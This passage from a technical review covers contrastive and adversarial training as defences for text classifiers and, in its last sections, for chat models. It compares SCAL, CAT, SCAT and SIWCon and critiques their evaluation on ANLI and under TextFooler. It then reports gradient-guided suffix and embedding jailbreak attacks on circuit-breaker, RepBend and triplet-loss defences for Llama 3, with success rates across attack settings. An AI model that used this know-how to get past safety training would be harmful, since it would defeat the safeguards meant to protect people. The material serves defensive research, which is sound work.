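| Stratified ablation with tuning | Unconditional, once the builder corrects the condition | The attacker only replaces tokens, and only in the user's message | A refusal that stays the same, for far fewer tokens than the published radii |
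| Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing | Unconditional, by its own description | The suffix fits in the reserved space, and its tokens and their embeddings stay within the certified limits | A certificate for generated text, with no published radius in the abstract |

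## Training an encoder with supervised contrastive adversarial learning

Supervised contrastive adversarial learning adds computation during training, not when the finished model is used. The model therefore processes each text only once, whereas randomised smoothing runs it many times. The training combines a contrastive loss, which compares vectors, with an adversarial step, which produces attacked versions of the training texts.

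### The contrastive loss

The loss compares the vector of one text, called the anchor, with the vectors of other texts in the same batch (the group of training examples processed together). One of these is the positive, which should be close to the anchor, and the rest are negatives, which should be further away. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

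If the anchor's similarity to the positive is s, and its similarities to the negatives are n₁, n₂ and so on, then

loss = −log( e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(n₁/τ) + e^(n₂/τ) + …) )

The fraction works like the probability of picking the positive out of the whole group. When it is close to 1, the loss is close to 0. The builder chooses the temperature, τ, a positive number that controls how much a small difference in similarity matters.

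Suppose there are two negatives, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3.

| Similarity of the positive | Loss at τ = 0.05 | Loss at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

With τ = 0.05, a positive similarity of 0.9 and negative similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, the exponentials are e^18, e^12 and e^6. The positive makes up 99.75% of their sum, so the loss is about 0.0025. If an attack lowers the positive similarity to 0.6, equal to that of the nearer negative, the positive's share falls to about half and the loss rises to 0.69.

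A low temperature concentrates training on the hardest comparisons. At τ = 0.05, the negative at 0.6 counts about 400 times as much as the one at 0.3, whereas at τ = 0.5 it counts less than twice as much. At the lower temperature, a slight increase in the positive's similarity also reduces the loss about 200 times faster when that similarity is 0.6 than when it is 0.9. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, derive this property in general and point out that it removes the need to search for hard examples separately.

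### Using labels to choose the pairs

Without labels, the usual positive is an altered copy of the anchor, such as a cropped version of a photograph. The negatives may include other examples of the same class, so the loss can push the encodings of two dog pictures apart. Khosla and colleagues prevent this by treating every example in the batch with the anchor's label as a positive. The loss is the average of the expression above over all the positives.

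Averaging outside the logarithm in the loss, rather than inside it, raised a standard network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 67.4% to 78.7%. *SINCERE* (2023), which revisits this loss, observes that it was originally justified mainly by its empirical success.

The denominator contains all the positives, so the loss can't reach zero when there is more than one. With three positives, the lowest possible value is log 3, or about 1.10, so a loss that levels off there isn't a sign that training has failed.

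Gunel, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning*, brought class-based positives to text. They trained RoBERTa-Large on a weighted average of two losses:

(1 − λ) × classification loss + λ × contrastive loss

The classification loss is the standard cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The weight λ is between 0 and 1.

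The gains were largest when labelled data was scarce. With 20 labelled examples, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 75.7% on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and from 85.9% to 88.1% on the film-review sentences of SST-2. With 1,000 examples, the SST-2 gain was 0.1 points and not statistically significant. With full training sets, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 88.8% to 90%, but only two of the six gains were significant.

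Gunel and colleagues also describe their models as more robust, meaning robust to noisy training data. They added noisy examples by translating training texts into German and back. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy rose from 52.7% to 59.7%. The test texts contained no attacks, so this doesn't show how the models would cope with an attacker.

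### Moving the embeddings

The adversarial step comes from *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016). Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the method adds small changes to their embeddings instead.

Write x for all the embeddings of a text, joined into one long list. The gradient, g, is a list of the same length that gives the rate at which the classification loss rises as each entry of x increases. The perturbed text is

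x_adv = x + ε × g/‖g‖

Dividing g by its length ‖g‖ and multiplying by ε gives a shift of length ε. For example, a two-entry gradient of (3, 4) with ε = 0.5 would give a shift of (0.3, 0.4).

For a small ε, this is approximately the shift of that length that raises the loss most. Random noise of the same length raises it much less, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. When Miyato and colleagues compared the two on IMDB reviews, every version of adversarial training beat every version with random noise.

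During training, the embeddings' norms could grow so large that a shift of size ε no longer matters. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

They also say that the method isn't meant as a defence, because a shifted embedding usually corresponds to no word and an attacker who submits text can't alter the embeddings directly. They propose it only to improve ordinary accuracy by making the classifier less sensitive to small changes. Later work that presents the same step as a source of robustness therefore needs its own evidence.

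### SCAL step by step

Miao and colleagues call their method SCAL. For each batch of labelled texts, it works as follows:

1. **Clean pass.** The program runs the texts through the encoder and the final layer, and computes the classification loss.
2. **Gradient.** It finds the gradient of that loss with respect to each text's embeddings and shifts the embeddings by ε in that direction.
3. **Perturbed pass.** It runs the shifted embeddings through the same encoder and final layer, and computes a second classification loss with the same labels.
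4. **Comparison.** An extra layer converts the encoder's two vectors for each text into a form used only for the contrastive loss. The positive pair is the text and its own perturbed copy.
5. **Update.** The program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss:

½ × (clean classification loss + perturbed classification loss) + α × contrastive loss

The weight α is a constant below one. Miyato and colleagues treat the shift as fixed in the last step, so that the encoder isn't trained to change how the attack is computed. Each batch needs an extra pass through the encoder and an extra gradient calculation. After training, the builder can discard the contrastive layer.

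The denominator of the contrastive loss is worth checking before implementing SCAL. Miao and colleagues include the positive in the denominator of their general definition, but their formula for SCAL omits it and includes the anchor's similarity to itself, which is always 1. At τ = 0.05, this adds a term of e^20, about 3,000 times as large as the term for a negative with similarity 0.6. With that negative and a positive with similarity 0.9, the loss would be 2.0 instead of 0.002, and the negative would have almost no influence.

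### What "supervised" means in SCAL

Labels affect SCAL's two classification losses and the direction of the shift, but not which texts it pairs. The contrastive loss treats every other text in the batch as a negative, even one with the same label. In a balanced batch of 32 film reviews, about 15 of the 31 other reviews share the anchor's label, and the contrastive loss pushes them all away from the anchor. The classification loss favours putting them on the same side of the boundary. Both are possible because texts can be on the same side without being close together, but the contrastive loss doesn't gather a class into a compact group.

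When there are many classes, a text often has no class-based positive in its batch. If a batch of 32 texts is drawn at random from 150 equally common classes, about four in five have no partner with the same label. The contrastive loss can still use a perturbed copy of each text as a positive, because one is always available.

*Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (Pan, Hang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, CAT, that pairs texts in the same way as SCAL but differs in three details. CAT shifts the model's embedding table instead of the embeddings of each text, so every occurrence of a word in the batch moves in the same way. It moves each number in the table by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Its negatives include the perturbed copies of the other texts as well as the originals, so each text in a batch of 32 has 62 negatives.

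| Method | Positive | Negatives | How labels affect the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla and colleagues; Gunel and colleagues | Every other example with the same label | Examples with different labels | They determine the pairs |
| SCAL (Miao and colleagues) | The text's own perturbed copy | Other texts, whatever their label | They determine the direction of the shift |
| CAT (Pan and colleagues) | The text's own perturbed copy | Other texts and their perturbed copies, whatever their label | They determine the direction of the shift |

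One could combine the approaches by counting both the perturbed copy and the texts of the same class as positives. Khosla and colleagues' formula already allows this because it accepts any number of positives.

### Results on ordinary language tasks

Most of SCAL's published results are for unattacked texts. On GLUE, a collection of separately scored language tasks, BERT-base (the smaller of BERT's two standard versions) averaged 81.65 with ordinary training and 83.4 with SCAL.

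To separate the effects of the two parts, Miao and colleagues also trained models with only one of them. They did this for three tasks: MRPC (recognising paraphrases), CoLA (judging grammar) and RTE (judging whether one text follows from another).

| Training of BERT-base | MRPC | CoLA | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6 | 56.3 | 67.5 |
| Contrastive only | 90.7 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| Adversarial only | 91.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 |
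| SCAL | 92.0 | 61.7 | 69.7 |

Contrastive or adversarial training alone gave most of the improvement. On RTE, adversarial training alone scored 70.0% and SCAL 69.7%, but that difference shouldn't count for much because it is a single example in a development set of 277. The same applies to TREC, where SCAL assigned nine of the 500 test questions to the wrong topic, contrastive training alone ten and ordinary training fifteen. On AG News, which has 7,600 test items, SCAL raised accuracy from 94.2% to 95.3%, but adversarial training alone reached 95.0%.

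Pan and colleagues' results are similar. CAT raised the GLUE average from 83.5 to 85.2 for BERT-Large and from 88.1 to 89.4 for RoBERTa-Large. For RoBERTa, adversarial training accounted for 0.8 points of the gain and the contrastive loss for another 0.5. This time the contrastive loss helped on RTE, raising the score from 85.6 with adversarial training alone to 87.4, but it slightly lowered the score on CoLA. Neither model's overall gain on RTE was statistically significant.

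The contrastive loss made more difference on difficult chatbot requests, chosen for wording unlike that of the training examples. Average accuracy over three datasets was 88.1% with ordinary training, 88.8% with adversarial training, and 90.1% with adversarial training and the contrastive loss together (CAT). On the full test sets, CAT also came within 0.1 points of ordinary training while using half as much training data.

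These gains are evidence that the methods can help a classifier cope with unfamiliar wording. Pan and colleagues didn't test CAT against any attack.

### The evidence from ANLI

Miao and colleagues' evidence for robustness comes from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built by paying people to fool language models. Each writer got a passage and one of three labels, and wrote a statement to match the label, which meant it was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. If the model chose the wrong label and other people confirmed the writer's, the example could go into the test set. Writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and groups of increasingly well-trained RoBERTa models in the second and third.

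Miao and colleagues took the comparison figures from *InfoBERT* (2020), which proposes a rival method of the same name, and did not rerun that method themselves. InfoBERT limits how much information the embeddings carry and ties the vector for the whole text to words that an attack is less likely to disturb.

The overall scores they report appear to be unweighted averages of the three rounds, whereas InfoBERT's weight every example equally. These methods differ because the third round has 1,200 test examples and the others have 1,000 each. The last column below therefore gives each overall score recalculated from the round scores, with every example weighted equally.

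| Training data and model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Published overall score | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ANLI examples, BERT | InfoBERT | 25.9% | 28.1% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| No ANLI examples, BERT | SCAL | 31.0% | 33.4% | 32.9% | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| No ANLI examples, RoBERTa | InfoBERT | 50.0% | 30.6% | 29.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| No ANLI examples, RoBERTa | SCAL | 46.3% | 33.0% | 29.4% | 36.3% | 35.8% |
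| With ANLI examples, BERT | InfoBERT | 63.3% | 48.7% | 43.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| With ANLI examples, BERT | SCAL | 64.0% | 47.6% | 44.3% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| With ANLI examples, RoBERTa | InfoBERT | 75.5% | 51.4% | 49.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| With ANLI examples, RoBERTa | SCAL | 71.1% | 52.9% | 50.3% | 58.1% | 57.6% |

With RoBERTa, SCAL's published lead of 0.1 points becomes a deficit of 0.4. Training on ANLI's own examples gives a deficit of 0.7.

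SCAL's only sizeable lead is for BERT trained without ANLI examples, where it scores 32.4% against 28.2%. But ANLI has three equally common labels, so random guessing would score about 33%. SCAL scores close to that in all three rounds, and guessing on 3,200 examples would often give an overall score as far from 33% as SCAL's.

A score below 33% is possible because the test set consists of examples that earlier models got wrong. The BERT-Large model that the writers fooled in the first round gets all of that round's test examples wrong by construction, and another BERT-Large model trained on the same data tends to make many of the same mistakes. A method can therefore raise the score from 28% to 33% just by changing which mistakes the model makes, even if the model gets no better at solving the examples.

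The choice of baseline also makes SCAL's lead look slightly larger. The 28.2% is for InfoBERT combined with adversarial training, but InfoBERT with standard training scored 28.7%, which would reduce the lead to 3.7 points. All InfoBERT's figures are for the large versions of the models, whereas Miao and colleagues' table doesn't give the size of theirs.

Even a clear improvement on ANLI would be limited evidence that a SCAL model is robust to an attacker, because ANLI is a fixed test set written to fool models that existed in 2019. An attacker would look for changes that fool the SCAL model itself, as TextFooler does by querying its target. ANLI also reflects a different threat model, since its writers composed new statements rather than making small changes to existing text.

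### The unsupervised variant

Miao and colleagues also propose USCAL, which trains an encoder without labels. Because this leaves no classification loss, they compute the gradient from the contrastive loss.

The program passes each text through the encoder twice. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, makes the two vectors slightly different, and these form the first positive pair. These steps come from an earlier method called SimCSE. USCAL then finds the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to the embeddings, uses it to shift the embeddings by ε so that the pair is harder to match, and adds a second contrastive loss between the text and the shifted copy.

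The tests measured how well the encoder's vectors represent meaning, and involved no attacks. They used pairs of sentences that people had scored for similarity, and compared the encoder's ranking of the pairs with the human ranking. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the average over seven datasets rose from 75.54 with SimCSE to 77.29 with USCAL for BERT-base, and from 76.50 to 77.33 for RoBERTa-base.

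### Choosing the settings

| Setting | SCAL | CAT | Gunel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of shift, ε | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.0001 to 0.02 | No shift |
| Temperature, τ | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.7; 0.3 usually best |
| Weight of the contrastive loss | Below 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1; 0.9 usually best |
| Batch size | 32 for BERT, 16 for RoBERTa | 16 or 32 | 16, with tests up to 256 |

The ε ranges for SCAL and CAT measure different things. In SCAL, ε is the length of the shift for the whole text, so if ε is 0.5 and 25 words move equally, each moves by 0.1. In CAT, ε is the amount by which each number in an embedding changes. A BERT-Large embedding has 1,024 numbers, so a word can move by 32 times ε. At ε = 0.02 that is 0.64, much further than the 0.1 in the SCAL example, even though ε is smaller.

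If ε is too small, the perturbed copy has almost the same classification loss as the original, and the contrastive loss starts near zero and provides almost no training signal. If ε is too large, the loss on the perturbed copies stays high and accuracy on clean texts falls. The builder can also compare the size of the shift with the distances between the embeddings of real synonyms. If the shifts used in training are much shorter than those distances, there is little reason to expect the model to resist synonym swaps.

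The loss on the perturbed copies should be higher than on the originals. If it is lower, the shift probably has the wrong sign. Miyato and colleagues' formula has a minus sign because they differentiate the log-probability of the right label, which falls as the loss rises. Pan and colleagues print the same minus sign in front of the gradient of the loss. Code that followed their formula literally would make each text easier to classify. Rim, Heo and Choi (2021) also print the minus sign there in *Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP*, which applies a similar method to language modelling and translation.

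With a very low temperature τ, one or two negatives dominate the loss. In SCAL these may well be texts of the same class as the anchor, since those are often the most similar to it. If so, texts with the same label drift apart while the contrastive loss falls. With a high τ, the loss stays high even when the vectors are well arranged. If the positive has similarity 1 to the anchor and 31 negatives have similarity 0, the loss is about 1.65 at τ = 0.5 and practically zero at τ = 0.05. The lowest contrastive loss therefore doesn't identify the best temperature, and accuracy on held-out texts, both clean and attacked, is a better guide.

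Gunel and colleagues' preferred weight of 0.9 on the contrastive loss probably doesn't carry over to SCAL or CAT. Gunel's contrastive loss separates the classes, which helps with classification. SCAL's loss separates individual texts, so with a weight that high, most of the training would go towards distinctions that aren't needed for classification. The weight is too high if the contrastive loss keeps falling while the classification loss stalls or rises. It may be too low if texts are no more similar to their perturbed copies than with adversarial training alone.

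A larger batch gives the contrastive loss more negative examples. When Gunel and colleagues increased the batch size from 16 to 256 with RoBERTa-Base, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on MNLI and 0.3 on SST-2. Training slowed from about 15 updates per second to 1.5, mostly because larger batches take longer under any loss.

More negatives don't always help. Rim and colleagues, who shift the embedding of only one word per sentence, measured perplexity (lower is better). On a small collection of text, it fell from 36.1 to 29.1 with ten negatives but rose to 36.9 with twenty. On a much larger collection, twenty was the best number they tried. They suspect that the small collection has too few distinct words, so the program is more likely to pick negatives that carry little meaning. SCAL has a different problem when there are few classes, because a larger batch brings in proportionally more negatives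 with the anchor's own label.

### Why no guarantee follows

A low contrastive loss means only that the perturbed copy is closer to the anchor than the negatives are. The copy and the anchor can still be far enough apart for the boundary between two labels to run between them. In the example at τ = 0.05, the loss is only 0.002 when the similarity is 0.9, but two vectors with that similarity are about 26 degrees apart.

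The contrastive loss applies to the output of the extra layer, while the classifier uses the encoder's vector. The extra layer can give similar outputs for two vectors that the classifier labels differently. The classification loss on the perturbed copy discourages this, but only for the copies the program makes.

Those copies are a small sample of the possible attacks. In each update, SCAL shifts each text's embeddings once, in the direction that would be worst if the loss were linear. Another shift of the same length may do more damage, and training on one text does not guarantee robustness on another. Even a proof that covered every shift up to ε would apply only to word swaps that move the embeddings by ε or less.

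*InfoBERT* includes a theorem that bounds the gap between performance on clean and adversarial data in terms of how much information the embeddings carry. The bound applies to performance over a whole distribution of texts, and its constants depend on that distribution, so it can't certify the label of any particular text. Applying the theorem also requires quantities that are impractical to compute exactly, so the training procedure uses approximations.

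## Testing contrastive defences under attack

Miao and colleagues tested SCAL's robustness on ANLI, a fixed set of examples. Such a test can show only that a model no longer makes certain known mistakes. A live attack searches for failures in the model being tested, so it can find mistakes that the set doesn't cover, including any that the defence introduced.

In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) ran TextFooler against an ordinary BERT classifier, then gave the resulting texts to a second BERT classifier whose training had begun with contrastive learning. The texts fooled the second classifier 19.7% of the time on AG News and 22.1% on IMDB. When they ran TextFooler directly against the second classifier, the attack succeeded on 80.7% and 87.8% of the texts that the classifier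 had labelled correctly. A developer who tested the defence with only the first set of texts would have concluded that it stopped about four attacks in five.

The training helped, but by much less than that. The live attack succeeded against the ordinary classifier 87.6% of the time on AG News and 99.0% of the time on IMDB.

### How the encoder studies make their pairs

The studies that ran live attacks on contrastively trained encoders date from 2021 to 2023 and tested BERT and older networks. Work from 2025 and 2026 applies contrastive training to chat models and jailbreak detectors.

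SCAL makes a positive by shifting a text's embeddings, whereas Meng and colleagues replace words. For each text, their program repeats four steps:

1. It calculates which way to move the text's vector to raise the contrastive loss fastest.
2. It picks the word whose embedding has the most influence on that loss.
3. It uses a pretrained BERT to suggest replacements for the word, and discards those that aren't close to it in meaning.
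4. It makes the replacement that moves the text's vector furthest in the chosen direction.

None of this requires labels, so the encoder can learn from any text. The negatives come from a queue of tens of thousands of recently encoded texts. The classifier trains afterwards, on labelled examples.

*SCAT* (Wu and Yeung, 2023) also avoids labels. It makes two copies of a text and replaces random words in each with others from the vocabulary. It then creates a third version by attacking one of the copies. The attack finds the words that most influence the contrastive loss and swaps them for plausible substitutes, which it picks at random to save time instead of searching for the most damaging ones. The contrastive loss draws all three versions together. Wu and Yeung then freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on top of it.

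*Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SIWCon, a defence that uses no attack during training. TextFooler and similar programs change the most influential words first, so SIWCon tries to make every word's influence small and roughly equal. It ranks the words of a text by their effect on the score for the correct label. It then makes one copy with some of the top 40% deleted and another with some of the bottom 40% deleted, and trains the model to represent both copies and the original similarly. The ranking formula uses the correct label, although the paper calls the method self-supervised.

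A fourth method, from *Supervised contrastive learning for robust text adversarial training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), pairs original texts with attacked versions that fooled the model. It uses only these pairs because they give the most information about where the boundary between labels lies. The abstract reports lower success rates for several attacks on several models but gives no figures.

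### Accuracy under TextFooler

The table compares BERT after ordinary training ("before") with BERT after training with each contrastive method ("after"). MR and SST-2 contain sentences from film reviews, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and DBpedia contains Wikipedia entries sorted by topic.

| Study | Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Under attack before | Under attack after |
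|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | AG News | 94.2% | 94.3% | 11.7% | 18.2% |
| Meng and colleagues | Yelp | 97.1% | 97.0% | 5.5% | 11.4% |
| Meng and colleagues | IMDB | 92.3% | 92.4% | 0.9% | 11.3% |
| Meng and colleagues | DBpedia | 99.2% | 99.1% | 20.5% | 25.3% |
| Wu and Yeung | AG News | 95.3% | 92.2% | 16.6% | 45.1% |
| Wu and Yeung | DBpedia | 99.4% | 98.5% | 20.1% | 48.3% |
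| Zhan and colleagues | MR | 86.1% | 84.3% | 8.3% | 30.7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | SST-2 | 91.7% | 90.8% | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| Zhan and colleagues | IMDB | 83.4% | 83.9% | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Meng and colleagues report how often attacks succeed on correctly classified texts, so we calculated their accuracies under attack from that rate and clean accuracy. These figures are approximate because, on three of the four datasets, the attack ran on only a sample of the test texts.

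Every method improved accuracy under attack on every dataset, but every defended encoder still got more than half of the attacked texts wrong. SCAT's gains are the largest, at 28 points or more, but part of them may come from freezing the encoder, which was not done for the ordinary BERT. The studies also used different attack settings and test samples, and the two BERT baselines on IMDB differ by nine points even without an attack, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

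Results vary with the attack too. Zhan and colleagues also tested SIWCon against DeepWordBug, which misspells words. Under this attack, SIWCon raised accuracy from 9.7% to 60.3% on MR, but only from 24.7% to 32.0% on SST-2, which contains very similar sentences. The large gain on MR is therefore probably due more to that dataset or its training runs than to the method.

SIWCon was designed around the order in which current attacks change words, so it may also be vulnerable to an attacker who knows this and tries a different order. TextFooler, DeepWordBug and similar attacks all start with the influential words, so tests with them can't show whether SIWCon has removed the damaging changes or only made them harder to find in the usual order.

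### How much the attacked pairs contribute

A gain over ordinary training doesn't show that attacked pairs are the reason for it. Any contrastive training on altered copies might have helped.

On AG News, Wu and Yeung replaced SCAT's attacked copy with a third random copy. Accuracy under TextFooler was 44.4%, compared with 45.1% for SCAT, so the attacked copy added less than one point. Under BERT-Attack, accuracy was 41.9% with the third random copy, compared with 31.7% for SCAT. SCAT was more accurate, at 58.7% to 55.9%, only after they stopped BERT-Attack from using antonyms.

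Wu and Yeung give less weight to the result with antonyms because swapping them in can produce unnatural text that simple rules could catch. That is a good reason to exclude antonyms for film reviews, where "good" and "bad" have different labels. But AG News is sorted by topic, and a business story is still about business when "rise" becomes "fall", so an attacker could use those swaps.

Attacked pairs made more difference in Meng and colleagues' experiments. When they instead made positives by translating texts into another language and back, accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was about 3%, compared with 11% for attacked pairs and 1% for no contrastive training. SIWCon's results fall somewhere between. When Zhan and colleagues deleted words from MR at random instead of by influence, accuracy under TextFooler was 22.3%, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary model and 30.7% for SIWCon, so random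 deletion gave more than 60% of SIWCon's gain.

A harder test is whether contrastive training adds anything to adversarial training that uses actual word replacements. Meng and colleagues trained classifiers on attacked texts, generating new ones for every batch.

| Accuracy under TextFooler | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.7% | 5.5% | 0.9% | 20.5% |
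| Contrastive training first | 18.2% | 11.4% | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial training | 70.7% | 45.8% | 22.7% | 82.7% |
| Contrastive training first, then adversarial | 72.2% | 48.0% | 23.5% | 84.3% |

Adversarial training produced nearly all of the improvement in robustness. Contrastive training added another 0.8 to 2.2 points, and clean accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary training. Adversarial training is the better choice for a builder who has labelled data and time for only one of the two. Meng and colleagues' contrastive method has the advantage that it can use unlabelled text, but that text needs to resemble the task's. Training on DBpedia reduced TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 99.0% to only 95.7%, while training on the film reviews themselves reduced it to 87.8%.

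The other two studies found larger gains over adversarial training, but both used a weaker form of it, generating attacked texts once and adding them to the training data. With this method, Wu and Yeung's BERT reached 29.0% on AG News under TextFooler, far below the 70.7% that Meng and colleagues got with fresh attacks. SCAT reached 43.8% in the corresponding run, and 50.0% when its classifier also trained on attacked texts. Differences in attack settings may explain some of the gap between 29.0% and 70.7%. But a fixed set of attacks has the same drawback in training as in testing, because the attacker can use changes that aren't in it.

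SIWCon added between five and seven points to adversarial training under TextFooler. For example, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 34.7% to 41.7%.

### Shifted embeddings and real words

Miyato and colleagues didn't intend their embedding shifts as a defence, and Wu and Yeung state that training on shifted embeddings typically fails to stop attacks on text. Meng and colleagues criticise earlier work on such training for either not considering robustness or testing it only on ANLI.

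These criticisms are plausible, since a real word swap may move an embedding much further than the shifts used in training, but they come from people proposing word-based methods. The obvious test is to train the same encoder once on shifted embeddings and once on replaced words, then run the same live attacks on both. The main experiments in these studies don't include this comparison, so they don't show how much protection a method like SCAL gives against TextFooler.

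Meng and colleagues' tests show how well training on one word-level attack protects against others. They used only their own attack for adversarial training, then tested against three more (TextFooler, PWWS and BAE-R), all of which replace words.

| Attack | Success on AG News before | After | Success on IMDB before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, used in training | 86.2% | 20.7% | 98.7% | 51.4% |
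| TextFooler | 87.6% | 25.1% | 99.0% | 75.3% |
| PWWS | 63.6% | 26.1% | 99.2% | 79.1% |
| BAE-R | 17.9% | 10.7% | 54.0% | 35.1% |

On AG News, most of the protection carried over to TextFooler. On IMDB, training cut the success rate of the paper's own attack almost in half but reduced TextFooler's by only a quarter. IMDB reviews are more than six times as long as AG News texts, which probably gives an unfamiliar attack more chances to exploit a weakness that training missed.

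Shifted embeddings are a more direct threat to open chat models, because anyone can download one and feed it any vectors they like. An embedding attack adds vectors that don't correspond to any words and adjusts them until the model starts to comply. Every string of words also has embeddings, so a defence that held against every possible set of added vectors would also hold against every text suffix of the same length. No training method covers every set, so both embedding and text attacks are worth running.

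### From circuit breakers to a triplet loss

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, ran both on a contrastive defence for chat models. The defence extends circuit breakers, a method that trains a model to produce nonsense instead of a harmful answer.

A chat model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes vectors, called internal representations, to the next. Circuit-breaker training compares the representations of the model being trained with those of a frozen copy of the original. The loss keeps the two close on harmless conversations, but on harmful ones it pushes the new representations away from the original ones until the angle between them is at least 90 degrees. This should stop the model from giving the harmful answers that the original representations led to.

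RepBend, a later method, uses straight-line distance instead of angle to measure how far it pushes harmful representations, and it also draws them towards each other. According to Simko and colleagues, it is difficult to train because that distance can grow without limit, so the developer has to choose carefully when to stop training.

Neither loss directly separates the new model's harmless representations from its harmful ones. The triplet defence adds this. It trains on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful pairs of prompts and responses, and handles each batch as follows:

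1. The frozen original and the new model both process the texts, and the program records their representations in the later layers.
2. The program averages the new model's harmful representations.
3. The loss draws each new harmful representation towards that average and pushes it away from its counterpart in the original model.
4. The loss draws each new harmless representation towards its counterpart in the original model and pushes it away from the harmful average.
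5. A further term keeps the new model's output probabilities on harmless text close to the original's.

The third and fourth steps use a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

loss = max(0, distance to the positive − distance to the negative + m)

The margin, m, is how much further away the negative has to be than the positive. Suppose m is 4, and a harmful representation is 3 units from the harmful average (the positive) and 5 from its counterpart in the original model (the negative). The loss is 3 − 5 + 4 = 2. Once the second distance exceeds the first by 4, the loss is zero and training stops widening the gap. This keeps the distances from growing without limit, as they do in RepBend.

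Drawing the harmful representations together is meant to make the model give the same kind of reply, such as a refusal or warning, to every harmful request. If the representations remained spread out, they could still carry the details needed for a specific answer.

#### Hard negative mining

Most chat models already refuse plainly worded harmful requests, so the representations of these requests may be a poor guide to what happens inside the model when a jailbreak works. During training, the second version of the defence creates hard negatives, which are harmful examples that are easily mistaken for harmless ones.

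The program inserts a small attack module between two of the model's layers and trains it to alter the representations so that the model produces harmful responses. These altered representations make up 30% of the harmful examples used to train the defence. Every 30 steps, the program trains a new module at another randomly chosen layer. In between, it keeps updating the current module so that the attack adapts as the model changes. This is adversarial training on internal representations, and it doesn't change the words of the prompt.

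### The attacks on Llama 3

Simko and colleagues compared both versions with the published circuit-breaker and RepBend models, all based on Llama 3 8B. They attacked the models with GCG, a suffix attack guided by the model's gradients, with a stronger variant called REINFORCE-GCG, and with an attack on embeddings.

Two automated judges assessed the replies. The HarmBench judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. StrongREJECT scores how harmful the reply is, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as successes. Each cell in the table gives the StrongREJECT success rate first and the HarmBench rate second.

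| Defence | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75% / 31.25% | 40.00% / 52.50% | 90.24% / 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.43% / 2.86% | 3.75% / 13.75% | 29.27% / 90.24% |
| RepBend | 0% / 2.86% | 6.25% / 11.25% | 39.02% / 73.17% |
| Triplet | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 12.20% / 65.85% |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 0% / 0% | 2.50% / 3.75% | 4.88% / 75.61% |

The lowest StrongREJECT rate for the embedding attack, 4.88%, means it succeeded on two of 41 harmful requests, but the HarmBench judge counted 31 of the same 41 as successes. Simko and colleagues explain that HarmBench's verdict tends to depend on the opening words, so it can mark a reply as harmful when the model begins by agreeing and then produces gibberish. StrongREJECT is the more relevant judge if the aim is to keep usable instructions from an attacker, but if the model is supposed to refuse, the attack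 succeeded about three quarters of the time.

According to the paper's introduction, the method cuts attack success from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE-GCG. No single model achieved both results. The version with hard negatives reached 5% and the version without them reached 0%, and different judges scored the two results.

The 4.88% figure comes from only 41 requests, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 16.5%. The lead over circuit breakers, which failed on 12 requests, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over the simpler triplet version, which failed on five, could be. Hard negatives also made the result slightly worse against REINFORCE-GCG, with two or three successful attacks out of 80 instead of none. If these differences are real, training on altered representations helps against embedding attacks but not against text attacks.

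#### Six settings for one attack

A live attack has settings, such as the step size and the starting phrase. Simko and colleagues ran the embedding attack with six combinations of settings and counted the attack on a request as successful if any combination worked.

| Defence | Lowest success rate for one setting | Highest for one setting | Any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 12.20% | 29.27% |
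| RepBend | 2.44% | 19.51% | 39.02% |
| Triplet | 0% | 9.76% | 12.20% |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 0% | 2.44% | 4.88% |

The attack success rates here are measured with StrongREJECT. Testing only one setting could have given a rate of 0% for circuit breakers, but an attacker who tried all six would succeed on 29% of requests. The choice of setting could also change which defence looked better. One setting broke RepBend about 20% of the time and circuit breakers 2%, while another broke RepBend 2% of the time and circuit breakers 12%. Simko and colleagues warn that attackers might succeed much more often with more settings and attempts.

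#### Which part of the loss helps

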